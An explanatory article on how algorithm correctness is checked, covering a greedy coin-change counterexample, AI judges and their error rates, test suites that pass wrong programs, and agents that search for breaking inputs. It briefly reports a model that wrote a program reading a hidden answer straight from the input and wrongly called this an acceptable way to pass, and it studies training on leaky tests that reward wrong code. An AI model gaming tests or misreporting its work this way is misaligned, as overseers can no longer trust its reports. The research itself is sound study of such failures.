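# Can AI judges verify the mathematical reasoning behind an algorithm?

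## What has to be shown before an algorithm counts as correct?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns an input into an output, such as a method for sorting a list or finding the shortest route between two towns. Anyone who proposes one for serious use should also give an argument that it produces the right answer on every input it may receive, and does so in the time available. Mathematicians and computer scientists have mostly checked such arguments by reading them. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write algorithms and arguments faster than people can read them, so researchers increasingly use other language models, called AI judges, to check the arguments.

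A stricter alternative is a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of a formal logic, but someone must first write the proof in the checker's own language. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) expects graders to keep working with ordinary prose for most proofs until proof checkers can handle the full range of research mathematics.

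Programming contests are convenient for studying how to check algorithms because the problems are stated exactly, submissions are marked automatically, and there is often a published explanation of the intended solution.

### The problem, the method and the code

CSES's *Minimizing Coins*, a practice task from an online collection, is typical. Given a set of coin values and a sum x, the program must find the smallest number of coins that add up to x, using each value as many times as needed. If no combination works, it must print −1. The input can have at most 100 coin values, each no larger than a million, and a sum of at most a million. These limits define what "every allowed input" means. The program may use one second of running time and 512 megabytes of memory. The page ends with a sample test, which is an example input with its answer. For coins 1, 5 and 7 and the sum 11, the program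 should print 3, because 5 + 5 + 1 = 11.

Contestants submit a program, and the contest's server runs it on a test suite, a larger set of inputs that they never see. According to *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of problems from leading contests, a coordinator and at least two expert testers usually try to break the suite until no known faulty or slow program passes it. A program can still pass with a mistake that no tester thought of.

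The server tests the program, so a verdict of "wrong answer" can mean either that the method is wrong or only that somebody coded it incorrectly. For this reason, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, object to the usual way of testing language models on contest problems. They had models write an editorial, a prose explanation of the method and why it works, before writing the code.

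The coin task shows how a program can fail even when the algorithm and the argument for it are sound. USACO Guide, a training site for contestants, warns against marking unreachable sums with the largest integer the machine can store, because adding one more coin causes an overflow. The number usually wraps round to a huge negative value, which the program then selects as the minimum number of coins. In Python, marking unreachable sums with the language's built-in infinity makes the program too slow for the time limit.

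### What a full argument contains

A proof of correctness has to show that, for every allowed input, the algorithm stops and gives the right output. In a contest, it also has to bound the time and memory used, since a correct answer that comes too late scores nothing. *Greedy Algorithms*, a course text from Hobart and William Smith Colleges, breaks the proof down further. Showing that a loop ends requires naming a measure of progress, showing that every round advances it, and explaining why it must reach the exit condition. Showing that the result is right requires stating a loop invariant.

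A loop invariant is a statement that holds before the loop starts and that each round preserves, so it still holds when the loop ends. This follows by induction, which proves a claim for all cases by proving it for the smallest case and showing that it holds for each larger case if it holds for the smaller ones. An exchange argument justifies a method that commits to one choice at a time. Chekuri and Hulett (2025) teach it by taking any other solution, finding the first decision where it differs from the method's, and showing that swapping in the method's decision leaves a valid solution that is no worse.

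### A rule that works for 5, 7 and 8

An obvious rule for paying an amount with the fewest coins is to use the largest coin that fits, then do the same with what remains. Computer scientists call such a rule greedy because each step takes whatever looks best at the moment and no choice is revised later. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, the rule pays 5 as 4 + 1, 7 as 4 + 3 and 8 as 4 + 4, each with the fewest coins possible. It would pass a test suite made up of those amounts.

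The rule pays 6 as 4 + 1 + 1, which is three coins, while 3 + 3 is two. Kozen and Zaks (1991), in *Optimal Bounds for the Change-Making Problem*, use exactly this case to show that greedy payments can be too long. An input like 6 is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the claim that the rule always works, however many other amounts come out right. Most of them do. No coin is worth more than 4, so an amount x needs at least x/4 coins, rounded up, and the greedy rule achieves that number unless x leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 4. It therefore goes wrong on 6, 10, 14 and every fourth amount after that, and on nothing else. (The sample test from CSES happens to catch the rule as well. With coins 1, 5 and 7 it pays 11 as 7 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.)

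Now suppose that the rule arrives with a proof. Amounts below 4 are easy to check by hand, and for the rest the author writes:

> Take a shortest payment of x. If it contains a 4, it agrees with the rule's first choice. If not, replace some of its coins that add up to 4 with a single 4. The total stays the same and the number of coins falls. So some shortest payment contains a 4. Set that coin aside and apply the same reasoning to the rest.

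This proof has the form of an exchange argument, and its only false step is "pick out some of its coins that add up to 4". The step fails for 3 + 3, because no selection of those coins adds up to 4. It works for 5, 7 and 8, because any way of making those amounts from 1s and 3s includes either a 3 and a 1 or four 1s. A reader who tries the proof only on the amounts in the test suite will therefore find nothing wrong.

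The step also fails at 9, because no part of the payment 3 + 3 + 3 makes 4. But the rule's own payment, 4 + 4 + 1, also uses three coins and is therefore correct, so a bad step doesn't always lead to a bad output.

With coins 1, 2 and 4, nearly the same argument is sound. A 2 can always replace two 1s, and a 4 can replace two 2s, so a shortest payment contains at most one 1 and at most one 2, which total at most 3. A shortest payment of any amount from 4 upwards must therefore include a 4, so taking a 4, as the greedy rule does, is correct. The two proofs read much alike but differ in a small piece of arithmetic about the particular coins. A checker has to do that arithmetic, because the style of the writing won't show whether it is right.

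People fall for such rules too. In a 2025 student contest at the National University of Singapore, many teams immediately coded a wrong greedy solution to one problem, according to the editorial reprinted by Hadhoud and colleagues. The editorial advises contestants to justify the idea or look for counterexamples first. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign call a proof of correctness "an absolute necessity" for greedy algorithms, which come naturally and are often incorrect.

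Tests can prove an algorithm correct if a theorem shows that checking those cases is enough. Kozen and Zaks proved that, for any coin set of three or more values that includes a 1, the smallest counterexample to the greedy rule, if there is one, is larger than the third-smallest coin plus one and smaller than the sum of the two largest coins. For coins 1, 3 and 4, the only amount in that range is 6, so testing 6 settles whether the rule is correct. For another coin set, if the rule uses the fewest coins for every amount in the range, the theorem implies that it does so for all amounts.

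### A method that always works

The repair is to stop guessing which coin comes first and try them all. Let f(0) = 0 and, for every larger amount x, let

f(x) = 1 + min f(x − c),

where the minimum runs over all coins c that are no larger than x. For x = 6 the candidates are f(5) = 2, f(3) = 1 and f(2) = 2. The smallest is 1, and one more coin makes 2, which is the payment 3 + 3.

The claim is that f(x) is the fewest coins that make x, and the proof is by induction. The claim is clear for x = 0. Suppose it holds for every amount below x. If coin c gives the minimum in the formula, adding c to a shortest payment of x − c makes a payment of x with f(x − c) + 1 = f(x) coins, so f(x) is at least the fewest coins possible. Now take a shortest payment of x, with k coins, and remove one of its coins, c. The remaining k − 1 coins make x − c, so f(x − c) is at most k − 1. The formula takes the minimum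 over all coins, including c, so f(x) is at most k. Therefore f(x) = k.

Much of Kozen and Zaks's paper depends on the same step, but with a much weaker requirement. Here a shortest payment only has to contain some coin, as any payment above zero must, whereas the false proof required it to contain one particular coin, the 4.

In the contest version, the coin set may lack a coin of value 1, in which case some sums cannot be paid. If f is set to infinity for those sums, the induction still holds and the program prints −1. A proof that tacitly assumed a coin of value 1 would not cover some allowed inputs, even if every line in it were true.

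Termination and running time are easier to prove. The program fills a table from f(0) upwards, with the loop invariant that every entry so far is the true minimum, and it stops after x rounds. Each round checks at most n coins, so the running time grows in proportion to n times x, which matches the figure in USACO Guide. At the contest's limits this comes to a hundred million simple steps, which a compiled program can run in a second, and the table takes about four megabytes. A function that calls itself to compute the same formula, without storing earlier results, would also be correct but far too slow to use, because with coins 1, 3 and 4 the number of calls grows by a factor of about 1.6 for each unit added to x.

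### AI judges and how to measure them

An AI judge is a language model asked to decide whether a program, an explanation or a proof is correct. It differs from the "online judge" used in programming contests, which is ordinary software that runs the tests. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), a paper about question answering, gives the basic set-up as v = LLM(q, r, c), where the model receives a question q, a reference answer r and a candidate answer c, and returns a verdict v.

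For algorithms, the candidate may be code, an editorial or a complete proof. The judge may have a reference, such as an official solution, and some judges can also run programs or use other tools. Without a reference or tools, a judge that reads the false coin proof has to notice the bad step or think of the counterexample, 6. If it can run code, it can compare the greedy rule with the table method on small amounts and find 6 almost immediately. A reference that contains the recurrence gives a strong hint, but a judge that rejects anything that differs from it will also reject valid alternatives. Hadhoud and colleagues address this with a separate label for correct editorials that take a different approach from the official one.

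A judge's output can also vary. The simplest is a verdict of right or wrong. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which covers grading mathematical solutions, distinguishes pointwise scoring, where the judge marks one solution on its own, from pairwise ranking, where it picks the better of two. A ranking is weak evidence of correctness, since both solutions may be wrong. A judge can also be asked to locate the error, which gives the answer that is easiest for a person to check. For example, a person can confirm that "no part of 3 + 3 makes 4" in a few seconds.

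A judge can err in two directions. False acceptance means passing something wrong, and false rejection means failing something right. Many papers call a false acceptance a false positive, but some use that term for the opposite error. An experiment on contest editorials by Hadhoud and colleagues gives real numbers to work with. An expert contestant labelled 22 editorials that two language models had written for the problems of a single contest, and found 15 correct and 7 incorrect. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then labelled the same 22 with the official editorials in front of it. The published figures are an agreement of 0.818 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.611, and only one set of counts fits both:

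| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: correct (15) | 12 | 3 (false rejections) |
| Expert: incorrect (7) | 1 (false acceptance) | 6 |

Agreement is the share of cases in which the judge and the expert give the same label, here 18 of 22, or 82%. This measure can make a poor judge look good, since one that accepted everything without checking would still agree with the expert on 15 of 22, or 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance), where "chance" is the agreement expected if the two graders assigned labels independently, each at its own usual rate. In this table chance agreement is 0.533, so kappa is (0.818 − 0.533) / (1 − 0.533), or about 0.61. A judge that accepts everything gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1.

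Precision is the share of accepted items that are correct, here 12 of 13, or 92%. It is probably the number to ask for when relying on an algorithm the judge has passed, but it depends heavily on how many of the items submitted to the judge are correct. The judge in the table rejected 3 of 15 correct editorials and accepted 1 of 7 incorrect ones. If it had the same error rates on 100 editorials of which only 10 were correct, it would accept 8 correct editorials and about 13 incorrect ones, and precision would drop to roughly 38%. The error rates are also uncertain. One false acceptance among seven incorrect editorials is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 58%.

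## What does passing the tests show, and can AI find the input that breaks a wrong program?

Passing a test shows that a program is right on one input, but a correct program must be right on every allowed input, and contest problems usually allow far too many to try. If the input is a list of 100,000 whole numbers between one and a billion, there are (10^9)^100,000 = 10^900,000 possible lists, and even a hundred billion tests would cover practically none of them.

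### What random tests can establish

Suppose a program gives a wrong answer on a share p of the allowed inputs, and somebody tests it on N inputs picked at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so the program survives all of them with probability

(1 − p)^N.

For p = one in a million and N = 100, the faulty program has a 99.99% chance of passing every test. A tester would need about three million random inputs for a 95% chance of catching the fault. Even at this failure rate, the program is wrong on 10^899,994 lists.

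The formula can also be used to estimate an upper bound on a program's failure rate from the tests it passes. A program that fails on 3% of inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing 100 random tests, so passing all 100 is reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 3%. For N tests, the bound is roughly 3/N. It shrinks as N grows but never reaches zero, so passing random tests can't establish that a program is correct on every input.

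The inputs people submit aren't random either. Users often have sorted lists, for example, and some programs fail or slow down badly on them, but a random list of 100,000 numbers is almost never sorted. Contest setters therefore design tests around likely mistakes. The formula doesn't apply to a designed test, because one well-chosen input can expose a fault that random inputs would almost never trigger.

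Hashing is an extreme case. To compare long strings quickly, some programs convert each string to a number between zero and about a billion and treat two strings as equal if their numbers match. Two different random strings match about once in a billion tries, so random tests will almost never catch the shortcut. But someone who knows the formula can compute the numbers for many strings and look for two that match. About 37,000 strings give a better-than-even chance, for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) builds this attack and a more algebraic one into an AI agent that writes inputs to break particular contest programs. The attacks broke every program that relied on such hashing, though these were only about 0.4% of the programs the agent faced.

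### When the inputs are few enough to try them all

Tests prove a program correct if they cover every allowed input, the expected answers are right, and the program behaves the same way each time. A program that takes a single 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which take about 72 minutes to test at a million runs a second. Most problems allow larger inputs, so exhaustive testing can cover only the small ones. For example, running a sorting program on all 55,986 lists of one to six whole numbers from 1 to 6 proves that it sorts those lists. Proving that a program is correct on the rest requires an argument, such as Kozen and Zaks's theorem on where the smallest failure of the greedy coin rule must lie.

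Small exhaustive tests are still worth running, because wrong methods often fail on a tiny input. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, report a case where such tests would have helped. The problem asks for the highest possible score from a list of numbers. Each move removes two neighbours and adds the difference between them to the score. The remaining numbers then close the gap, and moves continue until at most one number is left. Two programs passed every test in the benchmark, but on the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96 one printed 159 and the other 167.

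The right answer is 159. Removing 98 and 77 scores 21, then removing 86 and 25 scores 61, and then removing 2 and 79 scores 77. The faulty program got 167 by pairing 98 with 2 and 96 with 25. But 77 is between 98 and 2 and is never removed, so 98 and 2 never become adjacent. The program also stops with three numbers left, when the rules allow only one. It was solving an easier problem that ignores which numbers are adjacent, and the two problems have the same answer on many lists.

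Ma and colleagues found the input with a language model that they had trained to study two programs and write an input on which their outputs differ. The published code shows that trying every short list would have worked too. The programs agree on every list of even length and on every list of fewer than seven numbers, whatever their values, so tests that stopped at six numbers would have missed the fault. The programs differ on 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, where the best score is 3 and the faulty program prints 4. Only 2,187 lists of seven numbers use values from 1 to 3, and a computer can try them all in a fraction of a second.

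### How many wrong programs get through

Codeforces, one of the largest programming contest sites, doesn't publish its full test data, so researchers who want to mark programs automatically build their own test suites, increasingly with language models. They check a suite's accuracy by running it on programs the site has already judged and counting how many verdicts differ.

In *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the whole test suite. The model first writes three versions of a validator, a program that rejects inputs that break the problem's rules. The system tries each version on 40 sample inputs, 30 of them narrowly illegal, and keeps the one that classifies them most accurately. The model then writes generators for three kinds of input: every small case, random and extreme cases, and cases that push slow methods over the time limit.

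On 7,538 older problems, with programs written by human contestants, AutoCode agreed with 91.1% of official verdicts and HardTests, an earlier suite, with 81.0%. That is a clear improvement, but the gap is only a little over half the size of the one in Zhou and colleagues' summary, which puts AutoCode close to 99% and HardTests below 81%. The summary's two figures come from different problems. AutoCode's 98.7% is for 720 recent Codeforces problems, with programs written by language models, and the team couldn't run the older methods on those problems.

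Removing the exhaustive small cases raised the share of wrong programs that AutoCode accepted on the 720 problems only from 1.3% to 1.7%, so the other tests catch most of the same mistakes. Despite the 98.7% figure, with 33 programs per problem, about one problem in seven had at least one verdict that differed from the official one.

Shi and colleagues also measured the older suites, on 2,000 problems, and got very different error rates. The table shows Zhou and colleagues' results for the 7,538 problems, and Shi and colleagues' results for the 1,000 of their problems that have only one right output for each input.

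| Test suite | Wrong programs accepted (7,538 problems) | Correct programs rejected (7,538 problems) | Wrong programs accepted (1,000 problems) | Correct programs rejected (1,000 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% | 23.7% | 1.0% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% | 20.8% | 1.7% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% | 16.3% | 3.5% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% | 14.3% | 4.0% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% | – | – |
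| CodeContests+ with CodeHacker's inputs | – | – | 3.7% | 4.1% |

Shi and colleagues found that CodeContests has the highest false acceptance rate of the four older suites, while Zhou and colleagues found that it has the lowest. Invalid inputs probably explain part of this disagreement. Shi and colleagues found that 29% of the inputs in CodeContests violate the problem's constraints, and they removed invalid inputs before measuring false acceptance. An invalid input can crash a correct program, which would help explain the 46% of correct programs rejected. It can also crash a wrong program, which is then counted as caught even though its actual mistake was never tested.

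But invalid inputs can't be the whole explanation. Only 0.3% of the inputs in CodeContests+ are invalid, yet one team reports that it rejects 32% of correct programs and the other reports 4%. The teams sampled different programs, and Shi and colleagues also copied Codeforces's compiler set-up, which may matter. It is therefore safer to compare figures within a column than between columns.

The last row shows the results after Shi and colleagues added CodeHacker's inputs to the tests. False acceptance fell from 14.3% to 3.7%, and on another 1,000 problems, where several outputs can be right, it fell from 16% to 4%. The CodeHacker agent writes each input to break a known wrong program, so the rate may be higher for programs it was not given.

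Every test also needs a correct answer to compare the program's output with. AutoCode and CodeHacker get it by running a reference solution, which an invented problem doesn't have. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models make up both the problems and the tests, then ran several model-written programs on each input and took the most common output as the answer. When people checked a sample of 150 problems, 87.3% of those answers were right. Wu and colleagues warn that the vote can miss a mistake the models share.

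All the error rates in the table are calculated as if the official verdict were correct, but that verdict also comes from a finite set of tests. Codeforces lets contestants try to "hack" a program that has already passed by submitting an input meant to break it, and some of these attempts succeed.

For strong models, tests that accept some wrong programs distort benchmark scores less than the false acceptance rates might suggest, because a model that writes mostly correct programs submits few wrong ones. When the extra inputs were added, the score of DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini fell from 78.4% to 76.7%. Shi and colleagues count it as a finding that Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash dropped from just above GPT-5-Mini to just below it, but the gap was 0.2 points both times.

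### Training a model on leaky tests

Developers also use test suites to train models through reinforcement learning. The model writes programs, the suite tests them, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed. If the suite lacks a test that would catch a wrong program, training rewards the model every time it writes that program.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect in a July 2026 experiment, with the main analyses registered in advance. Zhang trained two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 short Python exercises, changing only the tests. For one version, the reward came from the original tests, about three per exercise. For the other, it came from a larger set of about 105. Zhang trained each version five times with different random seeds.

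The weak tests inflated the training score by 8.37 percentage points. But on exercises Zhang had held back, the version with the larger test set did only 0.20 points better, and with 95% confidence the true gap is below 0.75 points. The weak tests had rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the larger set. Zhang audited all of them and found that 47.6% were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as an extra test that rejected correct code or used an input the exercise didn't allow.

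Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them to predict where training would reward wrong programs. On the flagged exercises, 46% of the rewarded programs later failed the larger set of tests, compared with 2% on the rest.

Rewarding so much wrong code did little harm, apparently because the weak tests let through mistakes the model already made without teaching it new ones. The untrained model was already producing the same wrong outputs, and their share of the rewarded programs didn't grow during training. Longer runs with two other small models showed no growth either, although for one of them the test was too weak to rule out a modest rise. All of these models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were learning very short tasks, so the result may not hold for a large model that trains for much longer on contest problems.

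### Choosing among attempts with public or private tests

Weak tests do more damage when somebody uses them to pick one program out of many. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) uses 28 contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, all of which the model Qwen3-8B solves only some of the time. The problems have an average of 2.9 public tests and 37.5 private ones. The team filtered the model's attempts through test suites of different strengths and counted how many of the surviving programs passed every public and private test.

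All three existing methods did worse as the tests got weaker. The paper's own method, which trains the model on practice problems it makes up and ignores the real tests during training, held roughly steady. The comparison favours selection by private tests, because those same tests make up most of the final evaluation, and a wrong program that passes all of them counts as correct.

Passing a few public tests isn't enough to show that a program is correct on hard problems, for the same reason that an AI judge's precision drops when most of the solutions it checks are wrong. Suppose the model gets one attempt in a hundred right, and the tests accept every correct attempt and reject three-quarters of the wrong ones. Only about 4% of the attempts that pass are then correct. To raise that to 80%, the tests would have to reject about 99.75% of the wrong attempts.

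A few good tests can reject many wrong programs, so adding more isn't necessarily the answer. For one comparison, Yoshiyama and colleagues put together test suites that reject about three-quarters of the wrong attempts with only 1.5 tests per problem on average. They could choose such effective tests because they already knew which attempts were wrong.

Ma and colleagues got a similar result without knowing any right answers. For each problem, they ran 64 attempts on the same inputs and chose the program that most often gave the most common output. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a randomly chosen attempt was correct 62.8% of the time. This vote raised accuracy to 70.2% with random inputs, and to 74.5% with the same number of inputs generated by their trained model to target pairs of attempts. On four other sets of problems, the targeted inputs beat the random ones by 0.8 to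 6.3 percentage points.

### Asking a model for a counterexample

In early 2025, language models were poor at finding an input that breaks a given program. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, collected 324 programs that had given wrong answers on Codeforces, each for a different problem. They chose hard cases, giving priority first to programs that had passed the official tests before a contestant found an input that broke them, and then to programs that had passed many tests before failing one. They also dropped any program that a random input generator could break within a minute.

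The model received the problem and the wrong program, and had to write code that prints an input that makes the program fail. A script checked that the input was legal, ran the wrong program and a correct one on it, and counted a success if their outputs differed.

OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, found breaking inputs for 8.6% of the wrong programs. Sinha and colleagues estimated from its contest rating that it could solve 48.7% of the same programming problems from scratch. Showing it the correct solution raised its success rate only to 9.3%, which suggests that not knowing the right method wasn't the main obstacle. Letting the models run code while working raised DeepSeek-R1's rate from 5.8% to 8.6% but slightly lowered o3-mini's.

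Sinha and colleagues also told the models to work as many contestants do: write a random input generator and a slow, simple solution, then run both the slow solution and the suspect program on the generated inputs until their outputs differ. That didn't help o3-mini either. It succeeded on 8.3%. Across the models, 35% of attempts ended in a false counterexample, and in most of these the slow solution was wrong.

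Those rates are now out of date. A year later, the CodeHacker agent broke 64.8% of its targets with DeepSeek V3.2, 51.4% with GPT-5-Mini and 35.7% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. The agent runs the program on small inputs to check for suspected bugs, does calculations in Python, and then writes code to generate the attack. If an attack fails, it gets feedback and can try again. Reasoning seems to matter a great deal, since DeepSeek V3.2's rate was only 23.8% with step-by-step thinking switched off.

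The jump from 9% to 65% overstates how much the models improved, because Shi and colleagues targeted programs that had passed a public test suite but failed the official tests, while Sinha and colleagues filtered theirs for difficulty. The agent's added components probably account for less of the jump, since removing any one of them lowered GPT-5-Mini's result by at most 4.8 points. Stronger models have come out since, so current rates are probably higher.

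An AI judge can also assess a program just by reading it, without supplying an input that breaks it. Zhang tested this on some of the wrong programs that the weak tests had rewarded. For a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one correct program, GPT-5.6 rated the correct one higher about 96% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Small models had written those programs.

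Zhang then gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, wrong programs that the two models had written and that had passed the same weak tests. Their scores fell to between 59% and 64%, with no clear difference between judging their own programs and judging each other's. These results were exploratory and came from short exercises, but they suggest that a judge's performance on a weak model's mistakes poorly predicts its performance on a strong model's.

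### What a hit proves and what a miss leaves open

A counterexample can be checked without trusting the model that proposed it. Shi and colleagues count one only if a validator confirms that the input is legal, the reference solution handles it correctly, and the program being tested fails on it. Anyone can repeat these checks by running code, and the result holds even if the model found the input by luck or explained it badly.

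The validator and the reference solution must be correct. In under 5% of cases, Shi and colleagues needed experts to write or repair the checking programs, mainly for hard problems where inputs or outputs are difficult to check. Experts also checked 600 of the agent's inputs and found them all valid.

Without a reference solution, if a problem has one right output and two programs print different ones, at least one program is wrong, but running them doesn't reveal which. In the example from Ma and colleagues, somebody has to work out that no sequence of moves can score 167. For a new algorithm, the usual substitute for a reference solution is a slow program that tries every possibility. It can handle only small inputs and, as Sinha and colleagues found, it may be wrong too. Even a confirmed counterexample shows only that the program is wrong, and somebody still has to find out whether the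 error is in the method or only in the code.

Failing to find an input that breaks a program doesn't prove the program correct, but it can be evidence of correctness if the searcher is good. Suppose half of a batch of programs are wrong, and an agent that can break 65% of wrong programs fails to break one program from the batch. The chance that this program is wrong drops from 50% to 26%. If the agent can break only 9% of wrong programs, the chance drops only to 48%, so the failed search adds little evidence.

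Both figures hold only if the wrong programs in the batch are as easy to break as the ones used to measure the agent. Faults that survive careful testing are probably harder to find. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the two best models succeeded only about 4% of the time on programs that had passed all the official tests before a contestant hacked them. Repeating the same search may not help much, because a model that has misread a program once is likely to misread it the same way again.

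## Are the explanations that models give for their algorithms correct?

In June 2025, Zheng and colleagues had olympiad medalists diagnose by hand why programs failed on LiveCodeBench Pro, their benchmark of 584 contest problems. The medalists read 125 failed programs from OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 from human contestants with similar ratings. The model's programs had 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm than the humans' did, and 25 fewer in turning that logic into code.

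Some of that difference comes from looking only at failures. If a model rarely makes coding slips, most of its 125 failures will come from wrong ideas, even if it has no more wrong ideas per problem than a human does. The humans could also run their programs before submitting them, while o3-mini couldn't. Its programs failed the problems' sample tests 45 more times than the humans' did, and a contestant who sees a sample fail has a chance to rethink the method.

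The study's abstract also states that models often produce "confidently incorrect justifications", but the experiment wasn't designed to measure explanations. The prompt asked for a C++ program but not for an explanation of why it works. The medalists recorded the verdict, whether the root cause was the idea or the code, and whether the program failed a sample test. They had no label for a bad justification, so the claim rests on examples rather than a count.

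In one contest problem in the appendices, the program has to work out a hidden expression by sending queries to the judge's software. The model o3-mini-high, which is o3-mini set to reason for longer, wrote a program that tries to read the expression directly from the input, and wrongly presented this as an acceptable way to pass. The real contest never supplies the expression. On another attempt, the model wrote a program that handles only the simplest case and accurately described it as "almost certainly wrong on many hidden expressions".

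Another example shows how a half-finished idea can look complete. In this problem, each move takes any number in a list, adds 1 to it and sends it to the back. The goal is to make the first number as small as possible, then the second, and so on. DeepSeek-R1 noticed early that it should keep the smallest number, then the smallest number after that one, and so on, and send the rest to the back. This correctly turns 2, 1, 3 into 1, 3, 3. But R1 missed the condition for when to stop keeping numbers. On 2, 1, 4, 5, its rule sends back only the 2, giving 1, 4, 5, 3. Sending back the 4 and the 5 as well gives 1, 3, 5, 6, which is better because its second number is smaller.

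### Contest results since 2025

The best model in the LiveCodeBench Pro study solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. Models have since improved a lot. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Two of the five problems went unsolved by all 12 human finalists, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

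The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading contest for school students, followed in August. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 out of 600 under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The top contestant scored 498.27, a figure also reported in Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

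These results undercut the 2025 view that models code well but have poor ideas. One leading competitor wrote on X that AtCoder's finals require a lot of thought and relatively little code, so coding skill can't explain OpenAI's result.

But both contests score code, not explanations. A system can also get code accepted by trying again. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's system had failed several times on the two hardest problems two hours into the AtCoder final, and that it solved the first of them after about three hours. On the 2025 IOI problems, a smaller Nemotron model scored 291 points after training, and 468 when Ginsburg added a procedure that repeatedly generates, evaluates and refines different solutions. Such a system can respond to a "wrong answer" verdict by trying something else, without identifying which step of its reasoning failed.

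### Writing the explanation before the code

Hadhoud and colleagues tested explanations more directly in January 2026. They had 19 models write C++ programs for 83 problems from seven contests under three conditions. In the first, the model saw only the problem. In the second, it wrote an editorial and then coded from it. In the third, it received the editorial by the problem's setter or tester. Each model had one attempt per condition, and the researchers graded the programs with the official test suite.

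| Share of problems solved | No editorial | Model's own editorial | Expert's editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |
| Easiest third of problems | 41.3% | 43.1% | 59.9% |
| Middle third | 22.2% | 21.6% | 39.1% |
| Hardest third | 8.0% | 6.5% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |

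The same model writes the code in all three conditions, so the 14.6-point gap between the last two columns comes from the editorials. On average, writing its own editorial first did not improve a model's score, but the effect differed widely between models. Eight did better, ten did worse and one stayed the same. The expert's editorial helped all 19. GPT-5, the strongest of them, came out in August 2025, so current models would probably score well above these figures.

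GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, solved eight fewer problems with its own editorial than without one. The coding prompt may explain some of the losses. It told the model to follow the editorial exactly, so a model that noticed a mistake in its plan while coding was still supposed to code it.

Even with an expert's editorial, the models failed on 62% of the problems. Hadhoud and colleagues attribute these failures to coding because the editorial already supplies a correct method. They probably overstate the coding problem. Expert editorials are short and assume that the reader knows the standard contest techniques, so the model still has to fill in some of the reasoning. All 19 models wrote longer editorials than the experts did, and R1 solved two more problems with its own editorials than with the experts'.

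There is weaker evidence that asking for a proof can make a model's code worse. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, Jha and Jha (2026) gave two models 315 Codeforces problems and asked either for code alone or for a plan and a mathematical proof followed by code. Asking for the plan and proof cut GPT-4o's success rate from 46.0% to 36.8%. The success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model, went from 62.2% to 63.5%.

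Jha and Jha think GPT-4o wrote false proofs and then coded the wrong methods those proofs supported, especially on greedy problems. But they didn't count the false proofs, and they ran each program on at most three public tests. They also limited the proof and the code together to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, which cut some of Claude's answers short. GPT-4o also got worse in the experiment by Hadhoud and colleagues, going from six problems solved to three, so the effect may be real for that model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the result for Claude suggests that newer models may not have the problem.

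Another way to test an explanation is to give it to a different model. Hadhoud and colleagues had three open-weight models write code from editorials by five stronger ones. In every pairing, the coder did at least as well as it had with its own editorial, and often much better. The stronger models' editorials therefore contain information that another model can use. (Coding Triangle, a 2025 framework that the team names as the closest to its own, scores a model's editorials, code and tests separately.)

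### What an expert found in 22 editorials

Pass rates are only indirect evidence of whether an editorial is right, so the team also had an expert read some. For each of the 11 problems in a student contest in Singapore, the expert read one editorial by GPT-5 and one by DeepSeek-R1, without knowing which model had written which. The expert was an IOI medalist who had competed in the world finals for university teams.

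The expert judged 15 editorials correct, nine of GPT-5's 11 and six of R1's. The code for 12 of these passed the tests. Of the other three programs, two were too slow and one crashed. One of the slow programs used a fine method but converted numbers to text for every check.

None of the seven wrong editorials led to accepted code, but with so few editorials, the true rate could be as high as 41% at the 95% confidence level. The rate would probably be higher if the coder had been free to depart from the editorial.

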